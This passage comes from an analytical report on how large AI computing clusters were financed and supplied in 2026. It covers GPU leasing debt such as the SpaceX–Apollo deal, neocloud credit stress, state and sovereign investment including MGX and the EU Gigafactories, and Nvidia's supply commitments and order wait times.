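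Suppliers can also back their customers' financing. In the summer of 2026, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone led a $36 billion deal to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026) reports that Broadcom backstopped the deal, agreeing to bear some of the loss if the payments fell short. The backstop helped Broadcom make a large sale and moved part of the lenders' risk from a young AI developer to an established chip company. Apollo described the deal as the first under a financing platform that Broadcom hopes to expand.

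Nvidia supports CoreWeave's revenue instead of its debt. It has agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, through April 2032, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. That makes lending to CoreWeave safer, because GPUs without a customer would still bring in money.

In August 2026 Nvidia also formed a partnership with six investment firms, including Apollo and Blackstone, to raise up to $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Reports differ on who will benefit. The Straits Times' *Musk’s SpaceX in talks to borrow US$40 billion to buy Nvidia chips* reports that executives indicated the money would go to Nvidia's largest customers. Financial Express' *Is SpaceX’s $40 billion Nvidia deal the next big test* says the goal is to make borrowing cheaper for smaller customers. SpaceX got a $40 billion deal within three months, which fits the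 Straits Times account better.

### How the SpaceX–Apollo deal developed

SpaceX's deal with Apollo is the best documented of the large chip financings. People described the money as raised well before investors had agreed to supply it.

On 7 October 2026, the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg reported that SpaceX wanted $40 billion for Nvidia chips, with about $10 billion from bank loans and $30 billion from investment-grade debt. Bloomberg's sources said the talks were at an early stage and could end without a deal. Investors SpaceX had approached earlier said they had received a two-page deal memo.

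On 22 October, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* that the riskiest part of the debt would pay about 8.3%, while a safer part would pay about 7.75% and was likely to price the following week. Their sources' figures were close to the final rates, but pricing took another month.

On 24 October, SpaceX signed a binding commitment to enter a master lease with an Apollo-managed entity. The entity would buy the equipment in batches and lease each batch to SpaceX for 5 to 5¼ years.

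On 25 October, Musk announced on X that SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt financing for GPUs. Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, said it was unclear what he meant or whether investors had agreed on a price. SpaceX had a signed commitment, but investors had not agreed on a price. In finance, "closed" normally means that the final contracts are in force and the money is available.

On 26 October, SpaceX reported the commitment to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K, which US companies use for important events between their regular reports. SpaceX still had to meet conditions before signing the final lease, which it expected to do by the end of the year. It warned that deliveries and amounts could change and that the deal might not close. It had not yet set the interest rate, according to NDTV Profit's *SpaceX Agrees To $40 Billion Chip-Financing Deal With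 Apollo*. TNOnline's *SpaceX firma acordo de US$ 40 bi com Apollo para financiar equipamentos* explains that the $40 billion was principal and excluded interest and other costs. The 8-K was much more cautious than the post, and it is much better evidence because false statements in a filing expose a company and its executives to legal penalties.

On **20 November**, Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced that they had priced about $44 billion of notes, according to CNA, meaning that investors had agreed to lend at stated rates. The firms said that demand had exceeded supply, although they were selling the notes. The extra $4 billion may cover fees and the interest due before SpaceX starts paying rent.

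Delivery is expected in the first half of 2027, and each lease starts when its equipment arrives. Until then, the deal is evidence only of money for chips. Nvidia still has to supply them, and SpaceX needs powered buildings to put them in.

Reuters' *Apollo et Goldman mènent un financement par emprunt de 44 milliards* gives the rates on part of the debt, citing a source close to the deal. The largest piece, $25.2 billion due in April 2033, pays 8.259%. Another $4.4 billion due in 2031 pays 7.66%, and $2.6 billion of lower-ranking notes pays 8.36%. These pieces total about $32 billion. Reuters labels the senior pieces A2 and A3, so the remaining $12 billion may be an A1 piece with different terms.

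SpaceX had borrowed at a much lower rate in June, when it sold $25 billion of unsecured bonds. The bonds due in 2033 pay 5.65% (SpaceX, 2026), about 2.6 points less than the chip-backed notes due the same year. On $25.2 billion, the difference comes to about $660 million a year. SpaceX's ordinary bonds had also lost value in the meantime, so the gap doesn't show that chips are poor collateral.

### What the debt costs each year

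Multiplying a loan by the capital recovery factor from the last section gives the equal yearly payment that repays it. Suppose the owner of the 100,000-GPU cluster borrows 70% of the $11.1 billion cost of the racks, slightly more than the 65% that lenders supplied in Valor's deal. At 8.5% interest over five years, the factor is 0.254, so the owner pays $1.97 billion a year on the $7.77 billion loan.

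A hundred thousand GPUs at 80% use work 701 million hours a year, so the debt costs $2.81 per GPU-hour. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the base case | Payment per year | Per GPU-hour used |
|---|---|---|
| None (70% borrowed, 8.5%, five years, 80% use) | $1.97 billion | $2.81 |
| 5.35% interest, as on SpaceX's five-year bonds in June | $1.81 billion | $2.59 |
| 12.5% interest, as on xAI's bond in 2025 | $2.18 billion | $3.11 |
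| 18% interest | $2.48 billion | $3.55 |
| 100% use | $1.97 billion | $2.25 |
| 60% use | $1.97 billion | $3.75 |
| Chips and loan last three years | $3.04 billion | $4.34 |
| Chips and loan last seven years | $1.52 billion | $2.17 |
| The whole $11.1 billion borrowed | $2.82 billion | $4.02 |

The interest rate matters less than how heavily the cluster is used and how long it lasts. At 18% the debt costs 26% more than at 8.5%, while a drop in use from 80% to 60% raises the cost per hour by a third and a three-year life raises it by more than half. A high rate is a problem mostly because investors who demand 18% doubt that they will get their money back, so the firm may be unable to borrow a large sum at any rate.

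SpaceX's lease requires higher payments at the start than an ordinary loan. Each quarter, SpaceX pays a twentieth of the financed cost plus interest on the balance. If the lease rate is about 8%, payments on $40 billion come to roughly $10.8 billion in the first full year and $8.2 billion in the fifth. A new firm would find this schedule hard, because payments are highest while it is still getting the machines to work and finding customers.

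Google is renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for about $11 billion a year, under a contract that Verdict says runs until June 2029. Per GPU-hour, the rent is around four times the base-case debt cost. SpaceX says its AI investments pay for themselves in less than a year, which is just plausible if Google is renting GB200s. By the estimates in the last section, 110,000 GB200s would cost about $10.4 billion with their building, although running costs would lengthen the payback. The same number of Rubin GPUs would cost $18.7 billion and take about 20 months to pay back at that rent.

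Such rents may not last. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, but either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). SpaceX can count on only about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion, at any one time. Even if both customers stay to the end, their contracts run out in 2029, but the leases on the new chips last until 2032.

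### Credit tightens for neoclouds

In October 2026 investors began to doubt that neoclouds could repay their debts. Yields on some CoreWeave bonds reached 15% by the middle of the month. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a 60% chance of one, though such figures tend to be too high because the price also compensates the insurer for taking the risk. The cost of insuring SpaceX's debt also rose, reaching a record 2.66% a year on 23 October, a level more typical of companies with junk ratings.

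Two days later, Musk went further, claiming that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" lending to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He predicted failures and mergers among neoclouds. He gave no data, and he had a reason to make neoclouds look weak, because SpaceX competes with them when it rents GPUs to Google and Anthropic.

Nebius's chief executive, Volozh, partly agreed. He said that some sources of money, including asset-backed loans and debt markets, had temporarily become unavailable, but that Nebius had enough for its planned expansion. Lending had not stopped, since Nebius had announced a $3.5 billion loan from Citi on 22 October. But the loan falls due in October 2027, long before chips bought with it could earn back their cost, so Nebius will have to refinance it or repay it from another source. Nebius says it could offer $40 billion of customer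 contracts as collateral for later loans.

Investors became more optimistic in November. CoreWeave's revenue and profit margin beat expectations, and its shares rose 25% in a day, according to Mint's *Why this American stock skyrocketed 25% but plunged 6% later* (2026). Nine days later, Apollo and Goldman Sachs sold the SpaceX notes.

By 4 December investors wanted a much higher return on CoreWeave's unsecured debt than on a loan backed by its contract with Meta. The yield on its unsecured 2031 bonds came close to 18% that day, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI, one of its largest customers, was about 20% below its revenue target. A day earlier, lenders had competed to fund the $4.35 billion loan for Meta's GPUs at a rate near 7%. Musk's claim was therefore too strong, because a neocloud could still borrow against a contract with a customer that lenders trusted, although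 it would have struggled to borrow much on its own credit.

### Whether the financing is circular

Critics call much of this financing circular because Nvidia invests in a fund, the fund buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the sale as revenue. In the xAI plan, Nvidia would have contributed at most $2 billion of the $20 billion, and outside investors and lenders would have supplied the rest. Nvidia's share of the equity, which takes the first losses, was larger, at 25 to 29%. Without Nvidia, Valor might have had to raise more from others or borrow less.

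Supplier guarantees are a more serious concern, because the supplier is most likely to have to pay when it can least afford to. If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia would have to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity while its chip sales were falling. Lenders would also be seizing GPUs and trying to sell them to the same few buyers, in a market that export rules limit further. Raveni warns that chipmakers, neoclouds, customers and lenders could all lose money at once.

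CoreWeave's accounts partly support the critics. Its adjusted EBITDA in the third quarter was $2.26 billion, 2.7 times its net interest of $846 million. But EBITDA excludes depreciation of its chips, the main cost of the business. After depreciation, its adjusted operating income was $379 million, less than half the interest bill. The company expected to pay $1.05–1.15 billion of interest in the fourth quarter. It can keep operating only if its new clusters earn much more than the existing ones or if lenders keep lending.

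Lenders reply that they only need a customer to keep paying until the loan is repaid, even if CoreWeave or xAI doesn't prosper for decades, and that they can sell the chips if payments stop. Apollo called its first deal with Valor "downside-protected". In the 100,000-GPU example, the firm still owes $5.0 billion after two years of payments, so the lender could recover that balance by selling the racks for 45% of what they cost.

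That margin is thinner than it appears. A Rubin cluster costs half as much as a GB200 cluster with the same peak computing power, by the last section's estimates. If the next generation brings a similar gain within two years, the racks might sell for about half their original price in a normal market, and for less if many lenders were selling. Old GPUs may be worth more than this for now, because chips are scarce and CoreWeave raised its prices in July 2026. But the conditions that would make customers stop paying are likely to reduce the value of the collateral too.

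So the case for lending rests mainly on the customer contracts. That case is fairly strong when Meta is the customer, because Meta has a large business outside AI data centres. It is weaker when the customer is an AI developer that must raise money to pay its bills, or when the customer can leave on 90 days' notice.

### What an unproven firm could raise

The rates in these deals depend heavily on who will pay if the borrower cannot:

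| Borrower | Date | Interest rate or yield | What lenders relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | June 2025 | 12.5% | xAI itself |
| Valor's SPV | February 2026 | 7.375% | GPUs and SpaceX's guarantee |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | 5.35–6.65% | SpaceX, unsecured |
| Apollo's SPV for SpaceX | November 2026 | 7.66–8.36% | GPUs and SpaceX's rent |
| CoreWeave | December 2026 | nearly 18% | CoreWeave, unsecured |
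| CoreWeave, for Meta's GPUs | December 2026 | about 7% | GPUs and Meta's contract |

xAI's debt shows how a strong parent company can lower borrowing costs. X and xAI, which merged in 2025, had been paying $1.8 billion a year on $17.5 billion of debt, or more than 10%. After the merger with SpaceX, the combined company borrowed $25 billion at a cost of $1.5 billion a year, or 6%. The AI business was still losing money, but its lenders could now rely on Starlink and the rocket business for repayment.

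An unproven firm has no such parent and usually no large customer, so it would have to start by selling shares. If lenders covered 65% of the cost, as in Valor's deal, the firm would need $3.9 billion of equity for the racks in the example, plus up to $5.9 billion for the site unless it rented one. Few start-ups have raised that much, and a firm that gets the money from a sovereign investor may no longer count as privately funded.

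Even with the equity, the firm might not get the loan. Of the deals above, xAI's borrowing in 2025 comes closest to a large loan for a firm with neither a big customer nor a guarantor. But xAI already ran a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, had raised billions of dollars from shareholders and had Musk's backing. Without advantages like these, a firm would probably have to pay for its first chips almost entirely with equity. A billion dollars would buy about 9,000 Rubin GPUs at the price in the example, or fewer if the firm also had to pay for a building.

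Signing a contract with a creditworthy customer would improve the firm's chances of raising the money more than anything else it could do. If Meta or Microsoft promised to pay for the computing power for five years, lenders would mainly be judging that company's ability to pay, and a loan of several billion dollars would become realistic. Lenders would still have to believe that the firm could get the chips and run them, because a customer does not normally pay for a cluster that never works.

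## Ownership records: how much state money is in private clusters

A firm can sell shares to a sovereign fund, which invests a government's money, and still call itself private. Prospectuses and fund announcements often show that a state investor took part, but rarely whether the firm could have built its cluster without that investor. As defined earlier, a cluster has state backing only if the firm could not have built it without the state investor.

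### Five ways a state can help

The most visible kind of state help is investment, where a state fund buys shares and loses money alongside the other shareholders if the firm fails. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

States also lend money or guarantee loans, though examples for clusters themselves are scarce. In November 2025, the US Department of Energy lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's output. The loan helps supply Microsoft with electricity, but it doesn't pay for chips or buildings.

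A government can instead act as an anchor customer by promising, before a cluster is built, to buy computing time on it. The EU has committed €1 billion to such purchases from its planned AI Gigafactories, large clusters that private companies would build and run, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The original plan was closer to a construction subsidy. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes a €20 billion fund that would have covered about a third of each site's capital cost.

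Governments can also use diplomacy to help firms get chips. The EU signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the Gigafactory builders obtain hardware, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Large sites in the Gulf depend on US export licences, and in May 2025 the United States announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build AI data centres there. This help has no price and doesn't appear in any accounts, but for a firm that can't otherwise get chips, it could be worth more than a subsidy.

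### MGX and Gulf money

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its partners are Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign funds, and G42, a local AI and cloud company. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler and the UAE's national security adviser, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026).

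Between January and May 2026, MGX took part in four funding rounds that raised a total of $237 billion: $20 billion for xAI, $30 billion and then $65 billion for Anthropic, and $122 billion for OpenAI. It co-led the OpenAI round and Anthropic's $30 billion round, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

The amount MGX itself paid is not public. It plans to invest about $10 billion a year, so if it had spent a full year's budget on these rounds, it would have supplied 4% of the $237 billion. Its entire new $49 billion fund, which has invested in 14 companies, would be 21%. Neither figure is a firm ceiling, because MGX's sponsors may have invested alongside it, but other investors almost certainly supplied most of the money. MGX's influence may exceed its share, because the lead investors in a round usually negotiate the price and terms.

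It is also unclear how much of MGX's money belongs to a state. The firm describes the investors in its fund only as institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* (卜), citing Bloomberg, reports that they include sovereign funds from the region and pension funds from around the world. So some of the money that appears to be Abu Dhabi's belongs to other investors, including pension funds, although Abu Dhabi's leadership has a large say in where it is invested.

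MGX also joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as a partner in Stargate in January 2025. The venture aims to build up to $500 billion of US data centres by 2029, according to Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*. The partners did not announce how much each would pay, so MGX's participation is weak evidence of how much Abu Dhabi is financing.

State involvement is easier to see outside the United States. G42 is building Stargate UAE, OpenAI's first large campus abroad. Two governments are involved in a 1.4 GW campus near Paris, which MGX is planning with Nvidia, the French AI developer Mistral and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank. The partners later added a second site and spoke of up to 3 GW across France.

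### The EU's Gigafactories

The European Commission proposed the Gigafactories in 2025 as five sites, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the time it opened bidding in July 2026, it wanted up to seven, and it had replaced help with construction costs by advance purchases of computing time. InfoCom's *Γιατί η Ελλάδα βάζει 350 εκατ. ευρώ στην κούρσα των AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the maximum EU contribution for each site, from which the totals follow:

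| Type of site | Number | First phase, per site | Expansion, per site | EU total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | up to 4 | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Larger | up to 3 | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |
| All sites | up to 7 | €1 billion in total | €4 billion in total | €5 billion |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public total to €10 billion. The Commission hopes this will attract at least €20 billion of private money.

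Much less than €10 billion is certain. The €4 billion for expansion depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Eighteen of the 27 member states have pledged about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which relays a report by Politico. With the EU's first €1 billion, the total is €4 billion, or 13% of the advertised €30 billion. The Dutch government declined, writing that its budget had no room for the commitment. Greece has gone furthest towards paying, transferring €350 million to EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, in August 2026, before the Greek power company PPC had decided what kind of site to bid for.

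A Gigafactory would in effect be a neocloud built around government demand. Its private owners would raise the money and build the site, and they could show lenders a public contract, much as CoreWeave did with its Meta contract. But the EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, so if national governments contribute the same amount, public money would cover up to about a third of that cost.

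The owners would have to find customers for the rest, and Sieker doubts that Europe has them. In 2025 he argued that only leading AI developers need clusters of this size and that Europe had one such developer, Mistral. He recommended serving many smaller users instead. The tender allows hyperscalers and other global companies to be anchor customers. Open Future points out that a programme meant to make Europe less dependent on American technology companies may therefore need those companies' business to survive.

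Public bodies' purchases of computing time can amount to a subsidy, depending on the price and how much of the time they use. They are ordinary customers if they pay the market rate and use the time they buy, but if they pay for hours that nobody uses, most of the money is effectively a subsidy.

No winner has been chosen yet. El Derecho reports that the deadline for the larger sites has moved to 30 December 2026, with decisions due in early 2027 and construction starting later that year. The whole planned €30 billion programme equals about two quarters of SpaceX's recent spending on AI.

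### Three clusters financed privately

Amazon did not need a state investor for its site at New Carlisle, because it has large profits from other businesses to pay for the chips. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic needed one to afford the rent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's analysis of the company's share-offering filing, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It could therefore have paid the rent without GIC's $4.5 billion.

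That argument is weaker for the future. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, probably because he counts more than leases. Anthropic will need either much more revenue or more investors to pay for these commitments.

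The role of state money in SpaceX's Colossus 2 is less clear. MGX's investment in xAI's January 2026 funding round may have mattered, because xAI then had few other ways to pay for a cluster. SpaceX has since raised $85.7 billion in its own share offering, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026), and has borrowed tens of billions more. The US government is a major customer of SpaceX's rocket business, but it pays for launches, not the cluster. State money probably made Colossus 2 easier to finance at the start, but there is no sign that the later expansion depended on it.

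CoreWeave's GPU project in Dalton, Georgia, comes closest to being purely private. At the GB300 prices given earlier, the $4.35 billion loan against Meta's contract would buy about 63,000 GPUs, enough for a large cluster. Nothing public suggests that any government lent money, guaranteed debt or promised to buy anything. The list of lenders isn't public, so sovereign funds may hold some of the debt, but they would be earning interest like any other lender.

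### Tax exemptions

Most US states charge no sales tax on data-centre equipment. For the 100,000-GPU cluster in the earlier example, a 6% tax on $11.1 billion of racks would come to $670 million, or about 4% of the $17 billion total. That is a lot for a state to give up, but less than the uncertainty in the price of the racks. A firm could choose a state because of an exemption this size, but would be unlikely to abandon the cluster without one.

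An exemption written into general law does not count as state backing here, though the distinction can be unclear because some exemptions require a minimum investment so large that only a few companies qualify. Aid becomes directed when officials negotiate it for one project, for example through a grant, free land or a promise to buy computing time.

Governments differ in how much they want AI data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that some countries offer substantial subsidies to attract them, while legislators in some US states are advancing moratoriums on new ones and some governors are turning to taxes on their energy use. A company that builds in one of those US states gets little help from the state government.

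### Investors who are not named

Anthropic's filing identifies only two large shareholders. After the offering, Amazon owned around 14.7% and Alphabet 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable. The filing does not name investors with less than 5% unless they are selling shares in the offering. At the $1.4 trillion valuation expected at the top of the price range, 5% was worth $70 billion, so a state could have owned nearly that much of Anthropic without being named. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts MGX's gain on its Anthropic shares at $20 billion, well below that amount.

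Share ownership is also a poor guide to control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects the majority of the board. Strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. A sovereign fund could own several per cent of the company and have almost no say in where it builds. If the fund controlled a site or a power supply that Anthropic needed, it could have a great deal of influence without owning any shares.

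### Whether large clusters are really private

People who think private capital no longer needs states can point to companies' roughly 80% share of surveyed computing power and their fundraising. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Dealroom figures cited by NDTV. That is over 40 times what MGX plans to spend in a year. Brookings reports that some analysts expect hyperscalers to invest more than a trillion dollars in 2027, far more than the EU's €10 billion over several years.

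The opposing view, that some state is always a partner at the largest scale, is too strong, since Amazon could pay for New Carlisle itself. The claim also becomes trivial if any shareholding counts. Norway's sovereign fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so almost every large listed company would be state-backed. The best evidence for the view is that MGX invested in three rival developers, including two that run or rent some of the largest clusters. Brookings adds that Gulf funds could get these positions because several developers rely on outside capital.

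The label "private" therefore fits the hyperscalers well. It is less certain for developers that relied on outside investors before they had much revenue, and it fits poorly in the Gulf, where a state-linked firm builds the site and the chips need a licence from another government.

Better evidence on the developers would include how much each sovereign fund paid in each round and whether other investors were waiting to take its place. Investors reportedly wanted more Anthropic shares than the company was selling in November 2026, which suggests that it could have replaced any one of them by then. The 2025 rounds matter more because Anthropic had fewer alternatives then. Side agreements would also matter, because a fund that received a promise to build in its country or a reserved share of the computing power was doing more than investing.

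The EU's Gigafactory tender will soon provide a more direct test. If the losing consortia build their clusters anyway, they didn't need the public purchases. PPC is already planning a 300 MW data centre in Western Macedonia outside the Gigafactory programme. If PPC finishes it without directed aid, that will be good evidence that a site of this size can go ahead in Greece without the EU's help.

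## Suppliers' accounts of who gets the chips

A firm that has raised the money for a cluster still has to persuade a supplier to sell it the chips. Nvidia cannot make as many as its customers want, and companies that ordered one of its main GPUs in late 2026 reportedly faced waits of 26 to 40 weeks.

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would take only about one percent of world supply, so a new firm's main difficulty is getting a place among customers who ordered earlier. Suppliers keep their allocations (who gets scarce chips, how many and when) confidential, so outsiders must infer them from filings, executives' remarks and trade reports.

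### From wafer to rack

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, prints the processors on silicon wafers. Each GPU of the Blackwell generation, the one before Rubin, contains two processors as large as the printing equipment allows and eight stacks of HBM, its fast memory. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM by stacking memory chips and wiring them together vertically.

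TSMC then joins the processor and memory using CoWoS, its advanced packaging process. It sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. The interposer goes onto a substrate, a small board of many layers that carries power and signals between the package and the rest of the server. Substrate makers build these layers from copper and an insulating film, and Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, supplies nearly all of the film. Firms such as Amkor finish the package, and King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) tests nearly all of Nvidia's chips. Companies including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build the racks.

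AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026), a July newsletter article, reported that TSMC had sold all its CoWoS capacity through the end of 2026, with lead times running into 2027, and had also committed its 3-nanometre wafer lines through 2026. The article is a secondhand account, but it is consistent with TSMC's results. Revenue rose 36% from the year before, and gross margin was 68%, a level that is hard to reach with idle factories.

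| Stage | Main suppliers | Signs of how far ahead they have sold |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC, Samsung | TSMC's 3-nanometre lines full through 2026, Samsung's 4-nanometre lines through 2027 |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nvidia has agreements for several years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Amkor, SPIL | CoWoS full through 2026; Nvidia is reserving new Amkor capacity to the end of 2028 |
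| Substrates | Ibiden, Unimicron, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Kinsus | Nvidia is reserving new capacity into 2028 |
| Insulating film | Ajinomoto | – |
| Testing | KYEC | Nvidia is reserving space in a US plant that opens in 2027 |
| Rack assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | 14 to 26 weeks for new orders of GB300 systems |

The scarcest part limits the number of finished GPUs, so a buyer gains nothing by securing wafers if no memory is available. Suppliers are also slow to expand. Unimicron's new substrate plant in Taiwan should start supplying Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027 and won't reach full capacity until the middle of 2028.

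### How much Nvidia has already bought

Nvidia's purchase commitments are the best public evidence of how far in advance its suppliers have sold their output. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $279 billion of commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion three months earlier. The total reached $390 billion by late October, mainly because of memory agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

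| Fiscal year in which payment falls | Commitments in July 2026 | Commitments in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| **Total** | **$279 billion** | **$390 billion** |

Most of the increase is for the coming year. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and at the time its interim chief executive, told analysts that some supply agreements ran to the end of the decade. However, the sums after fiscal 2029 are still small.

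The $203 billion committed for fiscal 2028 is about as much as Nvidia can expect to spend on making its products that year. Its revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, if the last quarter matches its forecast. Kress expects growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028, which would bring revenue to about $741 billion. At the gross margin Kress expects, 72–73%, the cost of goods would be $200–208 billion. The match is only rough, because the commitments also include payments for factory capacity and for parts that Nvidia may use later. But it suggests that Nvidia has already lined up most of the supply it needs to meet its fiscal 2028 forecast. A new customer's GPUs would have to come from that planned output, since there is little sign of other spare capacity.

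These figures are the best evidence on this subject because they come from company accounts, but they have limits. Accountants audit only the annual report, so the July filing is unaudited, although executives have to certify it. Nvidia also says it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements before it places firm orders. The $390 billion is therefore what Nvidia plans to buy, and it could shrink if demand fell.

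### The October 2026 reservations

On 21 October 2026, at a conference in Berlin, Nvidia announced agreements with six suppliers to expand and reserve capacity for substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) describes further deals from November, including one with the substrate maker Kinsus.

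| Supplier | What Nvidia gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ibiden (substrates) | A share of a Japanese plant that will triple its capacity, for an advance of several billion dollars | Agreed earlier in 2026 |
| Unimicron (substrates) | Reserved capacity in an expansion in Taiwan | From spring 2027, in full by mid-2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics (substrates) | A large share of output, including from new plants in South Korea | By 2028 |
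| Kinsus (substrates) | More than 3.5 times its present capacity for Nvidia | – |
| Amkor (packaging) | Four times the present interposer capacity, in a $1.3 billion deal | By the end of 2028 |
| SPIL (optical engines) | 15 times the present capacity, then double that | Mid-2027, then the end of 2028 |
| KYEC (testing) | Space in a new US plant, for $1.1 billion | Production from April 2027 |

Optical engines turn electrical signals into light, so data can travel between racks with less power. Nvidia is starting to build them into the chip package, which adds another part that can be in short supply.

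According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia plans to have 2.5 times its present substrate capacity within three years, but the brokerage Fubon expects Nvidia's GPU output to rise by only about half, from about 8.2 million in 2026 to 12.4 million in 2028. This is partly because each new generation puts more components on a larger substrate. The number of GPUs therefore grows more slowly than spending on the supply chain, although each GPU does more work.

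The agreements pay for new factories as well as reserving capacity at existing ones, so rivals lose fewer substrates than Nvidia gains. AMD has also committed more than $10 billion to suppliers in Taiwan. Very little of the new capacity will exist before the spring of 2027, and much of it will arrive in 2028. For a firm that wants a cluster in 2027, the deals are mainly evidence that Nvidia itself considers capacity at these stages of production too small.

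### Who buys from Nvidia

Three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, about $42 billion in total, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia doesn't name them, and they may not be the companies that will use the chips, because a direct customer is whoever pays Nvidia, often a company that assembles servers for someone else. In the July quarter, customers with headquarters in Taiwan, home to several of the largest assemblers, accounted for 28% of revenue, or $27 billion, three times as much as a year earlier.

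The shares also change too quickly to show who has a lasting claim on supply. Three customers each accounted for at least 13% of revenue in the first half of the fiscal year, but in the second quarter only one of them passed 10%, the level at which US rules require disclosure. One of the other two must have cut its purchases from more than $16 billion in the first quarter to less than $10 billion in the second. That customer may have been switching between products, or its own customers may have moved their orders to another assembler.

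Nvidia uses purchase orders and its own sales data to estimate how much revenue comes from indirect customers, the companies further down the chain. It reports that some of them each account for 10% or more of its revenue. It also says that one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers.

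The split by type of customer is more useful to a newcomer. In the October quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data-centre equipment from Nvidia, while neoclouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion. The second group's share rose from 31% to 44% in a year, though it slipped by about a point in the latest quarter. Nvidia clearly sells a great deal to companies outside the big five, but it is less clear how far those sales make anyone independent of the five, because Nvidia attributes part of the group's growth to hyperscalers that rent from neoclouds.

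### How long a new order takes

eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* relays an article in the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, which cites unnamed sources in the supply chain. The reported wait for new orders of the B300, a Blackwell GPU usually sold in servers of eight, is 26 to 40 weeks. For the GB300, which combines the same generation of GPU with an Nvidia processor, it is 14 to 26 weeks, with the longest wait for a desktop workstation. Customers who ordered earlier are still getting deliveries on time.

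Anonymous trade sources are the weakest evidence here. People who sell servers benefit if buyers think they must order immediately, and eTeknix's account is inconsistent. It first warns that companies that ordered in the past six months may wait until mid-2027, then reports that existing orders are unaffected. The second version fits the figures better, because a firm that ordered B300s in early December 2026 and waited 26 to 40 weeks would receive them between early June and mid-September 2027.

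Executives' statements support the general picture but don't confirm the number of weeks. Kress said in November that demand was still above supply, and the July filing mentions "certain supply constraints". Nvidia has an interest in appearing sold out, since that encourages investors and leads customers to order sooner. Customers also tend to order more than they need in a shortage, which makes demand look larger than it is. Shareholders are still suing Nvidia over its statements in 2017 and 2018 about how much demand came from cryptocurrency miners. No court has found that the company misled them, but the case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell where demand for a chipmaker's products comes from.

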